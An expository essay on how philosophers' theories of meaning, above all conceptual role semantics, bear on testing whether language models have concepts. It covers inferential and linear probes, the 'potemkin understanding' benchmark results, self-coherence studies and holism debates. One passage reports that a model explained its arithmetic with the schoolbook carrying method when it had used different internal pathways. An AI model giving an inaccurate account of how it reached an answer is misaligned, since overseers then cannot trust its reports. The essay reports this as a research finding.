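# Testing Which Concepts a Language Model Represents with Multi-Step Inference Questions

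## Concepts, inferences and language models

A large language model is a program that takes in and produces text, using abilities it gained from training on an enormous amount of writing. People who rely on such a model often need to know which concepts it has. For instance, they may need to know whether a model that answers questions about contracts uses the concept a lawyer would recognise or only a similar one. One way to find out is to ask multi-step inference questions, whose answers depend on the concept at an intermediate step, rather than asking for a definition. The method is based on a philosophical theory of meaning, and researchers have begun to combine it with experiments on the models' internal workings.

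An example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows why a correct definition is not enough to establish that a model represents a concept. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote lines for an ABAB verse that did not rhyme and, when asked, said that they did not.

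The exchange doesn't show which concept the model has. The model may have the right concept and have made a mistake, as someone who knows what a prime number is may still call 91 prime. It may instead use a similar concept that matches the right one in definitions but differs from it in verse. Or there may be no single concept behind the three answers. Deciding between these explanations requires more questions and some account of what it means to have a concept.

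### Concept, content and inferential role

A concept is what a thinker or system uses to think about a kind of thing, and the same concept can be used in many thoughts. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals, so SPIDER is the concept and "spider" is the English word. Someone who believes that spiders have eight legs and hopes there is no spider in the bath uses SPIDER in both thoughts. The content of a concept is what it is about (spiders, in this case), and the content of a whole thought is what the person believes or hopes, such as that spiders have eight legs.

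The inferential role of a concept is the pattern of inferences it takes part in: what supports applying it, what follows from applying it, and what applying it rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a deliberately simplified role for "brother". From "x is a male sibling" one can infer "x is a brother", and from that, "x has parents". One could add that "x is a brother" rules out "x is an only child".

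The usual reason for including inference in an account of concepts is that something can respond to the right things without having the concept. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but nobody credits it with the concept of warmth. To have the concept RED, a thinker must also know that a red thing is coloured and that it is not blue. Reference alone is not enough either. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" name the same substance, yet a person who knows both expressions can accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does, because the two expressions play different roles in that person's thinking.

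### Conceptual role semantics

Conceptual role semantics turns these observations into a theory. In *Semantics, conceptual role*, Ned Block (1998) defines it as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in an agent's cognitive life, in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes a thought's actual effects and the effects it would have had in other circumstances. It excludes causes and effects that are unrelated to meaning. For example, if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is not part of their meaning.

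The best examples for this view are terms that people learn together. Block observes that students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and related terms together by solving problems with them, and that these terms have no definitions in words the students already know. Logical words are another good example. A thinker has the concept AND if accepting P and accepting Q lead to accepting "P and Q", and accepting "P and Q" leads to accepting each of them. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* also uses this example and traces the inferential approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars was arguably the first to put inference explicitly at the centre of a theory of meaning.

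Sellars distinguished several kinds of move that a speaker can make with a sentence. A language-entry move goes from the world into language, as when a driver sees the traffic light and thinks "the light is red". The driver then makes a move within language by inferring "I have to stop" from "the light is red", and a language-departure move, from language into action, by braking. Some theorists count only the moves within language towards meaning. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, explain that a theory meant to cover all of language needs the entry and departure moves too, because without them the inferences would not be connected to the world they are supposed to describe.

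A model trained on text alone can make only moves within language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for systems that may also process images and issue commands to software tools, which gives them something at least resembling entries into language and departures from it. Questions posed and answered in text still test only the moves within language.

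In a 1987 essay, excerpted at length in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman argued that the role of a concept includes its relations to things in the world, including past and future ones. The essay also distinguishes using symbols to calculate from using them to communicate. A person adding a column of figures uses numerals to calculate and normally communicates nothing until the sum is done. Harman took calculation to be the basic use, the one that gives concepts their content. If Harman is right, asking for a definition is an odd way to test for a concept, because people mostly produce definitions for others. A question that forces the model to work something out comes closer to testing how it uses the concept in calculation.

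Block and Harman describe inferential roles in terms of what thinkers do or are disposed to do. For Robert Brandom, a concept's content is fixed by the inferences a thinker *ought* to draw or may draw, and having the concept means grasping which inferences are proper. This difference matters for testing language models because a record of a model's answers shows its dispositions, but the tester has to supply a standard of correct inference to mark any of those answers wrong.

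Murzi and Steinberger also distinguish the claim that inferential roles determine what expressions mean from the claim that understanding an expression consists in knowing its role. A philosopher can hold either without the other, and test questions bear more directly on the claim about understanding. Mark Greenberg and Harman point out in their survey, also called *Conceptual Role Semantics*, that the theory need not identify a concept's content with its role. It claims that use explains content, which leaves open what sort of thing content is. A test can therefore start from the modest assumption that a concept's content depends partly on the inferences it takes part in. Even so, critics object that nobody has said which of a concept's countless inferences contribute to its content.

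### Formal and material inference

A tester learns most about a particular concept from material inferences, which are good because of what their particular words mean. Formal inferences, the kind in logic textbooks, are good because of their form alone. "If it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet" stays valid whatever sentences replace the two about rain and streets. Sellars's example of a material inference was "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet." He held that this argument is complete as it stands, and that someone who makes it thereby shows a grasp of RAIN and STREET. Logicians have traditionally treated it as incomplete, with a hidden premise such as "whenever it rains, the streets get wet".

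A model can answer correctly that if every wug is a dax, and Pim is a wug, then Pim is a dax. This is evidence about the concept EVERY but not about WUG, because no such concept exists. To learn whether a model has the concept RAIN, a tester needs inferences that would fail if another concept replaced RAIN, and such inferences are material.

Unlike formal inferences, material inferences can be defeated by further information. If a prompt adds that a city has roofed over its streets, the model should no longer conclude that rain will make them wet. So a model that rejects the inference may lack the concept, or it may be accounting for an exception.

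### Piantadosi and Hill on meaning in language models

Conceptual role semantics began as a theory about people. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) applied it to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, which replied to a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus has never seen anything the words refer to, so it cannot pick out a coconut from other objects. Bender and Koller concluded that predicting text, however skillfully, does not give a system meaning, because text alone gives it no reference.

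The reply starts with concepts that seem to have meaning without reference, such as "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. People can still reason about such machines well enough to explain why they fail. Piantadosi and Hill then turn to an ordinary object, the postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an entry in an online account. Nobody who knows the term has considered everything it could apply to, so a survey of referents cannot determine the concept.

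On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role. A stamp is, roughly, something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. POSTAGE STAMP is therefore connected to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and a change in one of these concepts changes the others. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew without being told that they could buy stamps with one. They make the same point with an example from Block, the equation f = ma. It states how force, mass and acceleration relate without defining any of them, and most people who use it could say very little about what the terms ultimately refer to.

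If content comes from role, and role consists in relations among a system's internal states, then testing what the system means requires examining those relations. Its architecture, training data and training objective do not settle the question, because they do not necessarily show how its internal states ended up related. For example, a symbol in a network means AND only if it combines with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way. So we cannot conclude that a model has no concepts because it only predicts the next word, or that it must have the concept COCONUT because it has read everything ever written about coconuts.

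Piantadosi and Hill treat whether training on text can produce the right relations as an empirical question. They see reason for optimism because people's concepts shaped the text and left traces in it, much as gravity shapes the moon's movements, from which an astronomer can infer it. They also cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that a model trained only on text recovered key features of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to each other.

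JUSTICE suggests that some concepts need no referent. POSTAGE STAMP shows only the weaker claim that a list of referents does not determine the concept. Neither example shows that COCONUT could do without any connection to coconuts, and Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that it could. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They grant that the octopus lacks some parts of COCONUT's role, such as what a coconut looks like, but has others.

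A more awkward problem is that much of their positive evidence is success at tasks such as extending stories, answering factual questions and solving quantitative problems. By their own standard, this evidence is indirect. They argue for examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, and a model may reach a right answer in more than one way. Their argument identifies what to examine but doesn't establish what those relations are.

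In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) go further than Piantadosi and Hill. They propose Brandom's theory as the right general account of meaning for language models, partly because it does not require settling first whether a model has a mind or intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposing view stated in its title.

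### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly using information from other positions. These vectors are the model's internal states. According to Arai and Tsugawa, early layers tend to capture features of single words, and deeper ones capture context and more abstract concepts. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program selects one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

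A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model answers a question. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer from a particular input, so they differ from one question to the next. The weights determine how one activation leads to another. The activations are the closest thing in a language model to the internal states that Piantadosi and Hill have in mind.

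Suppose someone asks a model whether a vixen feeds her young on milk. A natural route to the answer runs through MAMMAL: a vixen is a fox, foxes are mammals, and mammals feed their young on milk. The word "mammal" appears in neither the question nor the answer "yes", which makes MAMMAL an unspoken intermediate. The model may write these steps out before it answers. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and because each written token becomes part of the input, later steps can build on earlier ones. Or the model may answer "yes" at once. Any use of MAMMAL must then happen in the activations, within the model's fixed number of layers, and this is latent reasoning. (A model could also have stored the fact about vixens whole and used no intermediate concept at all.)

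The word "probe" has two separate meanings in this field. In one, a probe is a test question or task. Van Duijn and colleagues use the verb this way in the title of a textbook section, "Probing LLM Behavior Experimentally". An inferential probe is a test question whose answer depends on an inference that the concept supports, not on a stored definition. It is a multi-step probe if the model needs the concept at an intermediate step and the concept is not itself the answer, as with MAMMAL and the vixen.

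A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for MAMMAL, they would run the model on many sentences about animals, record the activation vector $h$ at some layer for each sentence, and label each sentence according to whether its animal is a mammal. They would then fit a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

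comes out near 1 for mammals and near 0 for other animals, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The weights in $w$ belong to the classifier, and the language model itself does not change. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about which animals are mammals, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

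A linear probe can detect MAMMAL in activations that the model does not use to answer the question about milk. It therefore does not establish the concept's inferential role, which is what the concept does in reasoning. Inferential probes test what the model can work out, but a correct "yes" to the question about the vixen does not show whether the model used MAMMAL to reach it.

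## What one correct answer fails to show

Teachers often accept a correct definition as evidence that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues, who reported GPT-4o's failed attempt at an ABAB verse, explain what a teacher must assume for this to be reasonable and why the assumption may not hold for a language model.

### Keystone sets

Take all the strings of text that bear on a concept. For HAIKU these would include possible definitions of the word and poems that may or may not be haikus. Call this set $\mathcal{X}$. An interpretation of the concept is a function

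$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$$

that assigns 1 to every string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might have, including $f^*$ and the various ways in which people get the concept wrong.

Nobody can compare a student's $f$ with $f^*$ on every string. Exams work anyway, on this account, because people go wrong in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

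$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow \ f = f^*.$$

In other words, a person who gets everything in $S$ right must have the correct interpretation.

Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If every member of $\mathcal{F}_l$ also belongs to $\mathcal{F}_h$, the exam is guaranteed to work for models for the same reason that it works for people. But if $\mathcal{F}_l$ contains an interpretation that no person has, the exam is no longer guaranteed to work, because that interpretation might match $f^*$ on the whole exam and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a mismatch behind a perfect exam result potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Each string that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

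Suppose there are only three strings to judge: the sentence "a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables", a 5-7-5 poem, and a 5-8-5 poem. Here are the correct interpretation and two mistaken ones.

| Interpretation | The 5-7-5 definition | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($f^*$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A mistaken person ($h$) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A mistaken model ($m$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people only ever have $f^*$ or $h$, the definition is a keystone set by itself, so an examiner need only ask for that. But $m$ also accepts the definition, along with any poem of roughly the right shape. Adding the 5-7-5 poem to the exam would not help, because $m$ is also correct on that poem. Only the 5-8-5 poem separates $m$ from $f^*$, and an examiner would have to suspect that $m$ was possible to think of asking about it. Teachers have seen a great many students' mistakes, but nobody has a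 comparable list of mistakes for models.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers marked 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

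When the model defined a concept correctly, the researchers counted how often it failed at three kinds of task. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra constraints, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

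The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses yes or no will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance performance. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples, while they failed a full 40% of the generation and editing tasks. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification in its main table and 0.55 in its appendix. The seven models' own figures average 0.55.)

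One of the paper's examples resembles a multi-step inference question. GPT-4o correctly explained that an uncle is the brother of a nephew's parent. It then had to decide whether a family included an uncle and a nephew, given that George is Paul's brother, Paul's wife is Paulina, George's mother is Rebecca and Rebecca's daughter is Justine. The correct answer is no, because George, Paul and Justine are siblings and the description mentions no children of theirs, but GPT-4o got it wrong.

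Because a single definition tests little, Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and some number of correct classifications. They then counted the concept as understood if the model could answer ten further questions. In the conference version, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no classification questions in the exam to 0.40 with four, which they call a modest gain. This standard is strict, though, if all ten answers must be right, because a model that answered each question correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right only about one time in five. The result therefore fits both models with stable but wrong interpretations like $m$ and models that make occasional mistakes on every concept.

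### Checking a model against itself

A model can fail these tasks because it consistently uses a slightly wrong concept, or because its answers conflict with each other. If they conflict, no single function $f$ describes them, since $f$ would have to assign both 1 and 0 to the same string. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having nine models each write five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each example it had written was an instance. They doubled the rate of disagreement, again so that 1 means chance, and called the result incoherence. Overall incoherence was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their own examples.

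They also ran a self-grading test, which began with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote and answered five related questions, then produced a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model graded both versions under a fresh prompt. The researchers expected it to accept its original answer and reject the altered one, and they counted any other grade as a potemkin. Potemkins made up 31% of the grades, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

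The figures below come from Mancoridis and colleagues. Generation and editing are plain failure rates, and the other three columns are doubled.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
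| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from incoherence as well as from wrong concepts. That seems right for GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, but it is hard to believe for DeepSeek-R1. R1 gave contradictory answers on about 2% of its own examples but misclassified about 24% of the examples prepared by other people. Perhaps R1 has some stable but wrong concepts. Or perhaps it generated easy textbook examples, so the consistency test left out the hard ones.

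The self-grading figure is supposed to be a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. A model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. If it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses a misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, a Claude model wrote a question about two people, one of whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, then rejected that answer when asked to grade it.

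Unless the question was ambiguous, an unexpected grade means that at least one step went wrong, but that step need not involve the concept. A model can understand compound interest and still get the arithmetic wrong. It can also fail to introduce an error when told to, and then the test records a potemkin even though the later grade of "correct" is accurate. The grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so one careless sentence in an explanation could lead it to reject a correct answer. The 31% is therefore a lower bound on how often something went wrong, and the rate of conceptual misunderstanding could be lower.

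GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 are by far the most incoherent models in the table, yet they have two of the three lowest self-grading rates. If incoherence and self-grading measured the same problem, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that models trained to reason at length before answering are more coherent than comparable models but no better at self-grading. The post's author has no explanation for this.

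### Missing concepts and missing skills

Calling a failure a potemkin implies that no person who could give the same definition would fail in that way. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same items. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues have since repeated the claim in a textbook, writing that models misapply the ABAB rhyme scheme in ways that no human who can define it would. The claim is easy to accept for that one verse, but nobody has measured whether it holds for the benchmark as a whole.

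The LessWrong post disputes the assumption directly. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they have memorised, so a definition may not be a keystone set even for people. A model that defines a concept and then misapplies it would be doing something that teachers see every year. The author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and regrets that the study has no human baseline. (The post halves all three of the main failure rates to undo the doubling, which makes generation and editing look twice as good as they were.)

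Many of the tasks also require abilities that are not part of the concept. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables, but a language model reads tokens, which often do not line up with syllables. Slant rhyme, the anapest and the Shakespearean sonnet also depend on sound. In game theory, a generation task could require a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse). Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, but even an economist who understood Pareto optimality might need several attempts at that table.

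Some of the marking was also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the vote about 41% of the time. In game theory, where the correct answer follows from the payoffs, it misclassified only about 9% of the examples. It may understand the psychological concepts less well, but someone who understands catastrophizing could also disagree with the psychologists about whether a particular post shows it.

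The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and the psychologist John Anderson later proposed that people turn stated knowledge into skill through practice. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can follow the procedures of expert investors, uses Anderson's theory to explain why models describe Warren Buffett's checks on an investment better than they carry them out in order. It argues that training on text supplies the statements but cannot supply the practice. This argument is too broad, because models trained on text do learn some general procedures. One model, for example, learned a single mechanism that handles both ordinary addition and questions such as which month comes eight months after June.

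*CNeo-Bench* (2026) gives a clearer case of a skill that lies outside the concept. It asks models to describe new Chinese words and then to restore the expression from which each word was formed. Like the potemkin rate, its failure rate covers only words that the model described correctly, and it is substantial for all five models examined in detail. One explanation the paper offers is that models have had little exposure to this restoration task because it rarely appears in text. Many English speakers understand "goodbye" and use it correctly without knowing that it comes from "God be with ye".

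Researchers can look for a missing skill by changing how a task is presented and checking whether performance improves. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tried this with a game in which competing firms choose where to locate. With standard prompting, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but never carried one out, and across all five prompting conditions it succeeded once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies in 5 of 27 attempts (18.5%) at first and in 7 of 27 (25.9%) under the most helpful condition. That improvement is too small to show much about what the model was missing.

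### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on newer models. The rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40 describe systems that developers have since replaced several times, so quoting them as facts about language models in general would be a mistake.

The nearest thing to a replication concerns coherence. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models themselves had identified in benchmark questions. In each test, a model produced something with a stated property and later judged whether it had that property. To correct for lucky agreement, Mancoridis and Hitzig used the score

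$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p},$$

where $C$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p$ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. For yes-or-no questions $p$ is one half, and the score equals 1 minus the incoherence measure from 2025, so the earlier overall result of 0.22 would be 0.78 on this scale.

In the two tests most like the 2025 one, models had to give a valid example of a concept in one and an invalid example in the other. Scores averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. The concepts differ from those of 2025, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that models have stopped contradicting themselves. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve its own question. GPT-5.2 scored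 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. As with self-grading, the low score could come from the rewriting or the solving.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared these scores with a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed as genuine mistakes. The models that agreed with themselves more often reproduced more of the errors, even after allowing for their general benchmark performance. Ten models are not many, and an association of this kind does not show that coherence causes mistakes. Still, it is a useful warning against treating coherence as a sign that a model has the right concept. The person who believes in 5-8-5 haikus is perfectly coherent. (Coherence across a whole hierarchy of categories is a more demanding test, and a later section covers it.)

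### Several mechanisms at once

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) interpret the ABAB exchange differently. When a person can explain something, others reasonably expect that person to be able to do it and to spot mistakes in it. This expectation assumes that a single understanding underlies all three abilities, an assumption Queloz and Beckmann call monophonic. They argue that language models are polyphonic. Each layer contains many mechanisms working in parallel, which read from the model's running vectors and add their results back in. No central component reconciles these contributions, and some are much more reliable than others. If explaining and doing depend on different mechanisms, a model can have one ability without the other.

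"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the ones and carrying, as taught in schools, which is a sound method but not the one it used.

On this view, GPT-4o had relevant knowledge when it gave the definition, since its answers before and after the verse were correct, but that knowledge failed to control what it wrote in the verse. Perhaps a suitable mechanism existed but did not become active, or became active but worked from a wrong description of the case. Other mechanisms may have outweighed it. The model may also have needed more computation than it could fit into producing one token, in which case letting it write out its steps could help. Or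 it may have no mechanism for producing rhymes at all. Queloz and Beckmann concede that the exchange does not show which of these occurred.

For some other tasks, researchers have looked inside a model and found that it made errors even though it represented the relevant structure correctly. Keyon Vafa, a co-author of the potemkin paper, and his colleagues had earlier trained a small model on the turns that Manhattan taxis take. The model sometimes made impossible moves, and they concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on forced detours and on trips much longer than those in training. Similarly, a model tested on syllogisms had a mechanism that judged validity correctly from logical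 form, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible and often outweighed it.

Parallel mechanisms also make success harder to interpret. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative with good accuracy, but it relied partly on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Swapping in a different actor's name often reversed the classification. Finding a shortcut does not show that a model lacks a reliable method, because rough methods can combine into a reliable one, as the two pathways for addition do. Failing to find a familiar mechanism does not show this either, because different sets of connections can perform the same task. When researchers searched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, twenty times for a set of connections that could perform a task by itself, they found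 several sets with little overlap.

The idea extends an argument by Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They held that a model can form something like a concept, a single internal representation that unites many descriptions of a thing, and still rely on crude word statistics for other tasks. It therefore makes little sense to ask how well a model understands in general, rather than which mechanisms it uses for a particular task.

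Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the current leading ones, so it is uncertain how far it applies to them. The abilities involved in understanding don't always go together in people either. Queloz and Beckmann cite the well-known finding that people who feel sure they understand a familiar device often discover how little they know when they try to explain it. They reply that the abilities still go together in people reliably enough for the usual inferences to work, but this is another claim about people that the potemkin study did not test.

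A more serious worry is that the polyphonic reading could be used to explain away any failure, since one can always suppose that the model had a sound mechanism and others overrode it. Evidence from inside the model can test this explanation. In a study of models that had to balance parentheses, researchers raised accuracy from near zero to almost 100% by strengthening the more reliable mechanisms, which must therefore have been present already. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment on the ABAB verse, so the claim that GPT-4o had the concept but other mechanisms overrode it is so far no better supported than the claim that it never had the concept.

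## Which inferences fix a concept

Any test of whether a model has the concept SNAKE must use some inferences about snakes and leave out the rest. The inference from "this is a snake" to "this is an animal" seems to belong in the test, but the inference to "my uncle would run away from this" does not, because it depends on a fact about the uncle. Philosophers have found it hard to say how these two kinds of inference differ, and some suspect that inferences cannot give a concept its content.

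### If every inference counts

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the difficulty as an argument with two premises:

1. The inferences that an expression takes part in at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. There is no principled distinction between the inferences that constitute its meaning and those that do not.
3. Therefore, all of its inferences constitute its meaning.

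Philosophers call this conclusion holism. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, uses an example to explain what is wrong with it. Suppose Ann infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", and Bob does not. If every inference contributes to meaning, this one is part of what Ann means by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", so Bob means something different by all three words. Ann and Bob would then not be disagreeing when she says that rattling snakes are dangerous and he says that they are not. Ann could not change her mind about it either, because her words would change meaning if she stopped drawing the inference.

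Holism, the view that every inference a person draws with a concept helps fix it, would make testing pointless. No model or person draws exactly the same inferences as another person, so every model and every person would fail a test for shared concepts.

Fodor and Lepore do not accept the argument. They point out that it goes from "no principled difference separates the inferences that count from those that don't" to "either all of them count or none do", and that slippery slope arguments like this often have true premises and false conclusions. They still think premise 2 is a serious problem for anyone who accepts premise 1.

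### Quine and the missing line

Premise 2 comes from W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic statement, such as "most bachelors can cook", also depends on what the world is like. If the distinction were sound, a tester could use the analytic inferences and ignore the others. Quine argued in 1951 that new evidence could lead people to give up any statement, and that no statement is therefore true by meaning alone. For example, "atoms cannot be divided" once looked like a definition, but physicists abandoned it.

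Fodor and Lepore add an argument from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase is determined by the meanings of its words and the way they are combined. Without this principle, they say, nobody could explain how people understand new sentences. Someone might think that brown cows are dangerous but that cows in general, and brown things in general, are not. The inference to "dangerous" is then part of the role of "brown cow", but it does not seem to come from the roles of "brown" and "cow". Whole inferential roles are therefore not compositional, and since meanings are compositional, they cannot be whole inferential roles.

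A theorist could instead identify a word's meaning with its role in analytic inferences alone, which are compositional. But this requires the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can accept inferential role semantics, compositionality and Quine's view together. Their book concludes that conceptual role semantics is false if Quine is right, and Boghossian emphasizes that condition in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*.

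Block thinks the argument from compositionality adds nothing to the original worry about holism. The role of "snake" could include the inference to "dangerous if rattling", and then the role of "rattling snake" would follow from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore find this preposterous because it would make "rattling snakes are dangerous" true by meaning. Block replies that calling it preposterous assumes that holism is false. That seems right, though Block also concedes that such huge roles are compositional only in a formal sense. They do not explain how a person who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.

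Quine's view has critics too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine attacked the idea of statements with no factual content at all, and a more modest kind of analyticity might survive. The encyclopedia also gives an argument that every theory of meaning needs some notion of analyticity. Replacing "bachelors" with "unmarried men" turns "all bachelors are unmarried men" into a truth of logic, "all unmarried men are unmarried men". If there is no fact about whether the original sentence is analytic, there is no fact about whether the two expressions are synonyms, and it is then hard to see how there could be any facts about meaning.

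Even if this argument succeeds, the traditional analytic truths are, as Block points out, too few to tell many concepts apart. Cats are animals, living things and grown-up kittens, while dogs are animals, living things and grown-up puppies. Swapping "cat" with "dog" and "kitten" with "puppy" leaves this list of truths unchanged. A test that separates CAT from DOG therefore has to include ordinary facts that nobody considers true by definition, such as that dogs bark.

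### A small core or a degree of similarity

One way to avoid holism is to say that each concept has a small core of essential inferences. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argues that having a concept means finding certain transitions in thought compelling, without needing a further reason for them. For AND, these are the inferences from "P and Q" to P and to Q, and from P and Q taken separately to "P and Q". People who find these inferences compelling in this way share the concept, even if they disagree about everything else.

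This works well for AND, but a core for SNAKE is much harder to write down. *Holophobia* proposes a weaker criterion, based on which inferences a thinker treats *as if* they were analytic. A tester could look for these inferences in a language model by presenting evidence against various candidates and seeing which ones the model keeps. However, two systems might keep different inferences, which would again raise the question of whether they share a concept.

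The other way is to require only similar concepts, not identical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to Block and Harman. Ann and Bob draw most of the same inferences about snakes, so they understand "snake" in nearly the same way, which is enough for them to communicate.

The usual objection is that similarity between concepts presupposes sameness of concepts, which it was supposed to replace. To count the inferences that Ann and Bob share, we have to know when two inferences are the same. Ann's inference from "snake" to "animal" is the same as Bob's only if they share the concept ANIMAL. Fodor and Lepore also object that if sameness of meaning comes in degrees, compositionality would have to come in degrees too, and they ask what it could mean for "John" to "sort of" refer to John. They grant that nobody has shown such a view to be impossible, but say nobody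 has any idea how to make it work.

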